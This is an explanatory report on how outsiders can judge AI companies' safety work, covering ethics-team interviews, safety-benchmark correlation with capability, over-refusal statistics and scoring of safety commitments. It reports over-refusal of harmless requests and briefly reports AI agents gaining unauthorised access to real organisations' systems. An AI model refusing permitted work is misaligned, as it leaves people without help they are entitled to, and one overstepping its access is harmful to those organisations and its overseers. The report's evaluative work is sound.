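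Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers had advised against it. Four participants declined to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, and recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews. This selection could distort the findings in either direction. Frustrated people may be more willing to talk, but the people with the worst stories may be the ones whose contracts forbid it.

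Both studies leave out company names to protect the people interviewed. This is necessary, but it means nobody can check an account against the product it describes. Staff in almost any department will say they need more money and more attention from management, and interviews can't show whether an ethics team is worse off than other teams.

A single interview can be misleading. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such issues rarely came up. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers could not check most of what they heard against public records in this way.

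Observation and experiments might help, but few researchers have used them. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, three observed and questioned people as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers often need an insider to get access to a company. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and one of Ali's co-authors works at Google. They may understand these companies better than an outsider would, but their employers have an interest in what they find.

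### What weak teams can still do

A team without formal authority can sometimes change a product. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. A man who worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse of a company's services, would find out who had influence on a team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. In several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, volunteers investigated possible bias in models due for release, and their findings led those organisations to create full-time teams.

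Ali and colleagues conclude that "ethics washing" is too simple a description of such companies, but they also reject the companies' claims of structural reform. Some problems get fixed and similar ones don't, depending on employees' personal connections. That is better than nothing for the people the unfixed products would have harmed. But a company can't honestly present it as a safeguard, because the protection may disappear when one well-connected employee changes jobs.

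The staff of a symbolic office can be entirely sincere, because the behavioural definition doesn't depend on their motives. Some make large sacrifices for their sincerity. The man in trust and safety had left an earlier employer, where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day without any protection. Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their own work was turning into box-ticking, so critics who say this are often repeating what the staff already believe.

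Calling every team a sham still does harm. A company that lets its safety team stop a launch would get no more credit than one that puts up posters, even though it has given up more. Staff would also lose one of their better arguments, since many of them win management's support by saying that responsible work protects the company's reputation. But bad press was the most common reason for action in the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, so these teams would be even weaker if critics kept quiet. Critics can avoid most of the damage by being specific. For example, a company can act on the complaint that its team can't delay a release, and the team might be glad to hear it.

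### Closures, resignations and frontier companies

Companies have also shut down teams they once advertised. Twitter, now X, disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, and other technology firms have dismissed whole groups of researchers who studied the effects of AI on society. If a company carries on as before after closing a team, the team wasn't central. But a company might also close a team because the team had begun to get in the way, which would be evidence that it once had some power. Outsiders can learn more by asking who took over the team's duties and whether they can still delay a product.

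Most of the interview research concerns older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants or recommend products, but some researchers have moved on to newer systems. *Organization Matters* (2025), for instance, is an interview study of red-teamers, who attack generative AI models to find their flaws. Deng and colleagues call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may produce different problems. For these companies, outsiders have to rely mainly on resignations, public statements and published policies.

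*Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts how a large group of senior researchers left OpenAI together around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in 2024 and said publicly that the company's safety culture had not kept up with its products. A resignation like that suggests that a senior person had lost an argument about priorities, and it takes a greater personal sacrifice than an anonymous interview. Leike's account is still only one side of the dispute, and he went to work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison with OpenAI.

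Some people who stay are just as blunt. Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Evidently he can say that the company doesn't have everything under control and keep his job, but that doesn't show whether he could stop a release.

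Companies' published policies contain little about internal authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Eight scored 10% or less on risk culture, which covers things like training and safety drills. Eight also scored 10% or less on whether staff can raise concerns, although xAI scored 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. These scores grade what the companies wrote, so a company may score low because its document is careless, or high because of a promise it doesn't keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found no evidence that Anthropic had empowered its trust and safety team, but it also relied on what the company had disclosed.

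*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, explains why a frontier company still needs a powerful safety office even if everyone who works there cares about safety. A good culture makes it easier for someone to raise an alarm and for colleagues to take it seriously, but somebody still has to run the safety checks and have the authority to act on the results.

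Anthropic ran such a check in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. A company that can run this search and publish such an embarrassing result has given somebody the resources to look and the freedom to report. But Anthropic ran the search after a rival's failure became public, much as the organisations in the 2019 interviews waited for outside pressure before acting.

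## What benchmark scores and refusals say about safety work

Interviews and policies show how a company organises its safety work, but not how that work affects its models, which outsiders can test directly. Benchmark scores are evidence of the work's substance, since safety work should affect how a model behaves. Refusals of harmless requests are mainly evidence of how that work looks to outsiders, because they are the only safety work many users ever see.

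### How to tell a safety gain from a capability gain

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. New models are usually better than old ones at most things, so a higher score on a safety benchmark can look like the safety team's achievement when it isn't. For example, a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer myths, so its truthfulness score can rise even if nobody worked on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues devised a way to detect such gains, and they use the term "safetywashing" for presenting them as progress on safety.

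The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It then rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.

Next they reduce each row to a single number, the model's capability score. They use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. This combination is called the first principal component, and a model's score is its weighted total. Models that do well on one capability test usually do well on the rest, so this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

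Finally, they compare the capability scores with the results of a safety benchmark, which they rescore where necessary so that higher always means safer. They use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. It is 100% if the two rankings match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is the method applied to five invented models.

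| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 75 | 65 |

Model E's maths score is 1.63 standard deviations above average, and its knowledge score is 1.41 above. The technique weights the two capability tests equally because there are only two and they broadly agree, so E's capability score is (1.63 + 1.41) / √2 = 2.15.

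Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, the models rank in the same order as on capability except that B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −30%. A customer who knew model E's maths and knowledge scores could have guessed its truthfulness score, even though the model's maker could advertise that score as a safety achievement. The jailbreak scores would have been much harder to guess.

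### What the method found in 2024

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability in chat models. They tested dozens of models that now look weak, such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, so their figures are out of date.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% |
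| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
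| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues judged which correlations were high by comparing them with the correlations among the capability benchmarks, which averaged 67.5%. They counted anything under 40% as low.

This yardstick makes safety benchmarks look slightly more like capability tests than they are. The 67.5% is the average correlation between pairs of capability tests, but the table compares each safety benchmark with the combined capability score, and a test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. Since the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability test should have a correlation of about 84% with it (the square root of 0.708). By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like capability tests, but Chatbot Arena looks noticeably less like one.

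Scores on tests of knowledge tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour did not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise bad conduct, which a capable model can do even if it behaves badly. Sycophancy benchmarks test whether a model repeats the answer its user seems to want, and more capable models did this more. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a rule, because they found that plausible arguments did not reliably predict which benchmark scores would rise with capability.

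Two ways of measuring the same property can also give very different results. A model is well calibrated if, when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers, 70% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. They differ because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and always assigns 90% confidence, while another is right on 60% and always assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. A company could replace the weaker model with the stronger one and report a large improvement in calibration, even though calibration had not changed.

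Ren and colleagues found a real case of this kind of confusion in BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Others supply it, and the designers included these only as a comparison. Scores on these comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

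### Is a gain that comes with capability still a gain?

If a new model gives fewer false answers about medicine, its users are safer, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a bigger training run. Ren and colleagues don't deny this. Their complaint is about who gets the credit and where researchers should spend their time.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, argue that problems which shrink as models improve will largely solve themselves, so safety researchers should work on the others. They add that greater capability also raises some risks, as the WMDP result suggests, so more capable models aren't safer overall just because several safety scores have gone up. This is sensible advice for a research funder. It is less useful for someone choosing a model today, who should want the more truthful one whatever the cause.

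A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP scores fall so predictably as models improve that, among ordinary models, the benchmark is close to an inverted capability test. But a company can't raise its WMDP score by building a smarter model, so the benchmark is hard to misuse in the way Ren and colleagues worry about.

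Correlations also depend on which models the researchers choose. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42 observed that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The commenter added that anyone could make a benchmark look independent of capability by picking the right models. adamk, one of the post's writers, agreed that the correlations don't show cause and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point. He also thought a plain average of the capability tests would have given much the same results as principal component analysis.

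### Newer models and agents

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, a broader question than Ren and colleagues asked. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not, especially those for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, which makes it less likely that the 2024 results came from one generation of models.

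Two bias benchmarks can disagree without either being bad, because "bias" covers several different problems. But if they disagree, a company can't support a general claim to be unbiased with one score. Yet Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model, and they found that this accuracy was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons badly.

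Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format was about twice as good as a shared subject at predicting how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. Benchmarks scored by another language model tended to agree with one another, so some of what looks like safety in their scores may be a writing style that the scoring models rate highly.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks ranked the same models very differently. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored highest for safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a weak model may score well because it can't complete the task.

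Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. Two kinds of safety had a correlation of −64% across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

Their most encouraging result for safety teams comes from a larger group of 41 models by 12 developers. Models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on who made them, as one would expect if developers' choices affected safety separately from capability. This isn't proof, because there were few models per developer and the knowledge tests don't measure every skill an agent needs. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that safety scores measure only capability.

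### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Even a benchmark that measures something distinct from capability may be a poor guide to harm in the real world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for dangers their designers already knew about. Only two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. They also found that 68% use single questions with no follow-up, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots. They coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

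Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% score safety as pass or fail, so a crude joke and instructions for a poison can count equally. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction with prior research, industry standards or published policies.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how many people encounter the failure. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But many more teenagers use ChatGPT, so Yu and colleagues estimated its potential harm at about 14 times Claude's. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations, and it doesn't count anyone who was hurt. Even so, it shows why two companies with identical scores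 may not have prevented harm equally well.

A model can also achieve a high pass rate on dangerous requests just by being overcautious. R-Judge, another benchmark in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, asks a model to read logs of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe log. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Such a program would be useless in an office, where most of what an agent does is harmless. Llama-3.1-8B came close to answering this way, labelling only 4% of the safe logs as safe.

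### Testing for needless refusals

Over-refusal is the same failure in a chatbot. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, how to stop a running program. The request is innocent, but a model that has learned to react to alarming words like "kill" and "python" will refuse it.

Testers therefore need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. XSTest, an early benchmark for this, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of a similar structure. For instance, the programmer's question might be paired with one about killing a person. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on the unsafe prompts but none on the safe ones. OR-Bench adds many more harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced tests that mark which words trigger a refusal, and others that use whole conversations.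 Needless refusals were especially common in the longer conversations.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models that anyone can download. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
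| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered many harmful ones, so its refusals annoyed people without providing much protection. Qwen made few errors of either kind, which suggests that a developer can get a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (−0.03).

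Desai and colleagues, by contrast, found that models which refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and Desai's team compared rankings, which one extreme model can't distort much. With only 21 models, the near-zero figure is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.4. The safest conclusion is that more cautious models usually refuse more harmless requests, but some developers' models refuse far more of them than others do while providing the same protection.

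Some needless refusals affect the people the safeguard is supposed to protect. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, because it might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. These refusals do nothing to prevent hatred, and someone who received one would have good reason to call the safeguard foolish.

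### Refusal rates in newer models

Anthropic publishes refusal rates for its models. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the company's results, three models from 2025 refused very few harmless requests on sensitive subjects: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary, gives 2026 refusal rates on child-safety topics of 0.67% for Opus 4.6 and 0.04% for Mythos Preview. These rates can't be compared with the figures for OR-Bench, because its designers chose prompts that models were likely to refuse wrongly.

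Progress has been uneven. Opus 4.5 refused more harmless requests than the model it replaced. Anthropic tested its coding tool on cybersecurity tasks and found that Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Despite these low rates, people filled social media with screenshots of Fable 5 refusing to discuss caterpillars. The likely explanation is that the model's refusal rate doesn't cover every safeguard around it. Fable 5 also has classifiers, separate programs that watch conversations and block those that look dangerous. A classifier can block a question that the model would answer, and the user still sees a refusal.

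Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, makes this distinction. It says that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests, but that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic openly accepts more mistaken blocks in exchange for a wider safety margin, though it says Fable 5.1's safeguards make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

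### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even an accurate safeguard can be wrong most of the times it stops a request. If users send 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, a safeguard that stops 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest will stop 45 harmful requests and 199 harmless ones.

| Requests | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
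| All | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Of the 244 blocked requests, 199 were harmless, so 82% of the refusals were mistakes. Yet the safeguard allowed 98% of harmless requests and blocked 90% of harmful ones. Most refusals were mistakes because harmless requests far outnumbered harmful ones. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the safeguard catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

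share of refusals that are mistakes = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp).

Catching every harmful request, instead of 90% of them, would lower the share of refusals that are mistaken only from 82% to 80%. Cutting the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests from 2% to 0.2% would lower that share to 31%. A company that wants its refusals to look sensible therefore gains far more from reducing wrongful refusals than from catching the harmful requests it still misses, although those could be the most dangerous.

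A safeguard looks worse when the danger it guards against is rare, because more of its refusals are mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite figures from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in which about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. If the invented safeguard were equally accurate on both subjects, and every such request were one it ought to stop, 98% of its refusals over self-harm would be mistakes, compared with 26% over sexual content. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably rarer still. A filter against the gravest harms is therefore likely to have the worst ratio of mistaken to correct refusals, even when its designers have done their job well.

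Whether 199 mistakes are too many depends on what the 45 successes prevented. The safeguard inconveniences between four and five innocent users for each harmful request it stops. That isn't worthwhile if it stops rude jokes, but most people would probably accept it if even one of the 45 requests would have helped someone make a weapon. The refusal rate alone can't settle this because it doesn't measure how severe the harms are or whether the person could have found the same information elsewhere.

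### What users see

In the example, the company's records would show that 82% of refusals were mistakes, but for a user who never asks for anything harmful, the figure is 100%. The people who made the 45 harmful requests know that the safeguard worked, but they are unlikely to praise it in public.

Regular users also encounter mistaken refusals more often than a 2% error rate might suggest. At that rate, someone who sends 100 harmless requests in a working week has an 87% chance of at least one, if errors occur at random. At an error rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 5%. In practice the errors aren't random, and a biology teacher or a security engineer will encounter far more of them than someone who wants recipes. These are also the people whose colleagues ask them whether a product is any good.

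A foolish refusal is also easy to share, because anyone can get the joke without knowing how the safeguard works. In 2023, users mocked Llama 2 for refusing to rename a file. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a complaint that Fable 5 had blocked a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". The account is secondhand, and it is unclear what the "under 5%" in its headline measures. But a story like this spreads no matter how often the error happens, while a filter that stops a harmful request leaves people nothing to post. Foolish refusals on political subjects also bring accusations of censorship.

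Some users may judge all safety work by these errors. Companies encourage this by using the word "safety" for everything from a chemistry filter to research on controlling future systems, and the filter is the part that gets in people's way. The judgment is partly fair, because a filter that can't distinguish a caterpillar from a pathogen shows users something about the filter and about how much testing the company did before launch. But it shows them very little about whether the company can keep an agent inside a closed test.

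Developers can reduce these errors without removing the protection. *Beyond Over-Refusal* reports that four Llama models answered many more harmless requests, while remaining robust against harmful ones, when they were told to ignore a misleading word or when the prompt was rephrased. Neither fix requires retraining the model. Companies could also publish how often their combined safeguards block harmless requests in ordinary use, along with an estimate of how many harmful requests they stop. Users, who see only the mistakes, could then weigh them against the successes.

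## Checking companies' safety promises against the public record

Many safety promises concern how a company behaves, such as who may handle a model, whom the company will warn about a danger, and what it will do if a test goes badly. No benchmark can test these promises, but outsiders can compare them with what the company has published since. Several groups of researchers have done so and scored the results, though the scores mostly measure how well companies document their conduct.

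### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight AI safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were voluntary, like the accord of September 2026, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by four researchers in August 2025, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of a commitment. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

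Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering by coin flip would agree on about half, so the vague wording of the promises evidently left a lot to judgment.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before.

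Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
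| Red-team models to find their flaws | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 17% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The companies promised to store unreleased weights securely, to run a programme for detecting threats from their own staff, and to give access only to people whose jobs required it. The researchers scored the companies on each of these promises, and only five clearly earned any points.

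| Does the company's published material show that it... | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| protects its weights against cyberattack? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| has a programme to detect insider threats? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| limits access to staff who need it? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |

The companies earned eight of a possible 48 points for weight security, or 17%, and 11 of them earned none. The paper is inconsistent about one of the 11, the data company Palantir, which gets zero in the summary but all three points in the detailed charts. Using the charts' score would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

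These judgments can depend on a policy's exact wording. Anthropic missed a point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights. The tools may have done so, in which case one more sentence in the policy would have raised Anthropic's score without making its weights any safer.

### Three things the scores can't show

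A company may have kept a commitment without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. But the need for secrecy only partly excuses the silence, since each of the three indicators was met publicly by at least one company.

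A high score for disclosure also doesn't show that a company performed well. The researchers counted a promise as kept when it didn't apply, so companies that make no sound or image models got full marks for marking AI-made sound and images. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without those indicators it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. The researchers also gave credit for any helpful step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

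The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because it didn't compare the companies with their own earlier conduct or with similar companies that never signed. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have advertised anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

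Still, outside scorers found that some companies had given themselves too much credit. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information about dangers because it had published material about its models. The researchers rejected this because the promise called for sharing more than what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying people who report security flaws, but it didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power, which fits what staff in such teams have told interviewers.

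### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Companies made more specific promises at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would respond if a model reached that level, and publish both in a safety framework. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that level.

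It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the non-profit SaferAI, found 12 companies that had published one and six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. The SaferAI count leaves two signatories unaccounted for, but by either count more than a quarter of the companies had broken a simple promise that posed no technical difficulty.

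Judging what the 12 frameworks contain is harder. SaferAI scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In SaferAI's view, a good framework states how much harm the company will tolerate and how likely that harm may be. It also pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection. For example, a company might write that if a model can break into a well-defended network in a test, its safeguards must block 99% of attempts to use it that way. The company stops if it can't meet the standard.

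Anthropic's safety framework scored highest at 34%, OpenAI's scored 33%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe" or "acceptable". Many also wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which doesn't commit them to taking those steps.

SaferAI concedes that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but it also calculated that a company copying the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap between the best provisions and the typical framework was in governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which is the least excusable gap because appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

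SaferAI checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could score well by setting clear danger thresholds that are far too high. The scores are also becoming outdated. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since rewritten it and withdrawn its pledge to pause unilaterally.

There is much less evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. SaferAI mentions one clear failure by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of safety evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits in tests of its hacking ability, and the final version, released in August 2025, contained no such limits.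 xAI technically broke no promise by exceeding limits it never adopted, but a scorer who read only the final version would not know that the company had dropped limits its own model exceeded.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at conduct as well as documents. The July edition, its fourth, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from company publications, journalism, benchmark results and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F, weighting the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, and then averaged the six areas.

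| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
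| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A few hundredths of a point can change a grade. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3, though one passage of the report still gives its grade as C+. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, and one reviewer joined the panel. Small changes in grade between editions may therefore be weak evidence about a company's conduct.

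The Index found cases where a company's conduct differed from its policy, which a study of policies alone would miss. For example, Meta's whistleblower protections are reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They also judged that reports of people using Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale justified xAI's poor grade for current harms.

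In the survey, companies sometimes disclosed facts they had not published elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, said that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, so its rivals may have done the same or worse without losing credit.

### The reviewers and the companies' replies

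The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to the institute's two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index*, all seven volunteered. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several share the concerns about advanced AI that the institute campaigns on.

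Reviewers' shared opinions can affect grades, even though they aren't a financial conflict. The effect is smallest where the evidence is a plain fact, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, and largest for existential safety, which concerns keeping future systems under human control. A reviewer who expects disaster will find almost any plan for that inadequate. One reviewer dismissed interpretability research as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention", which many researchers in the field would dispute. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is a political position rather than a safety practice.

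Readers also can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. SaferAI, by contrast, published a quotation and its reasons for each of its 780 scores, so a company can point to the judgment it thinks is wrong.

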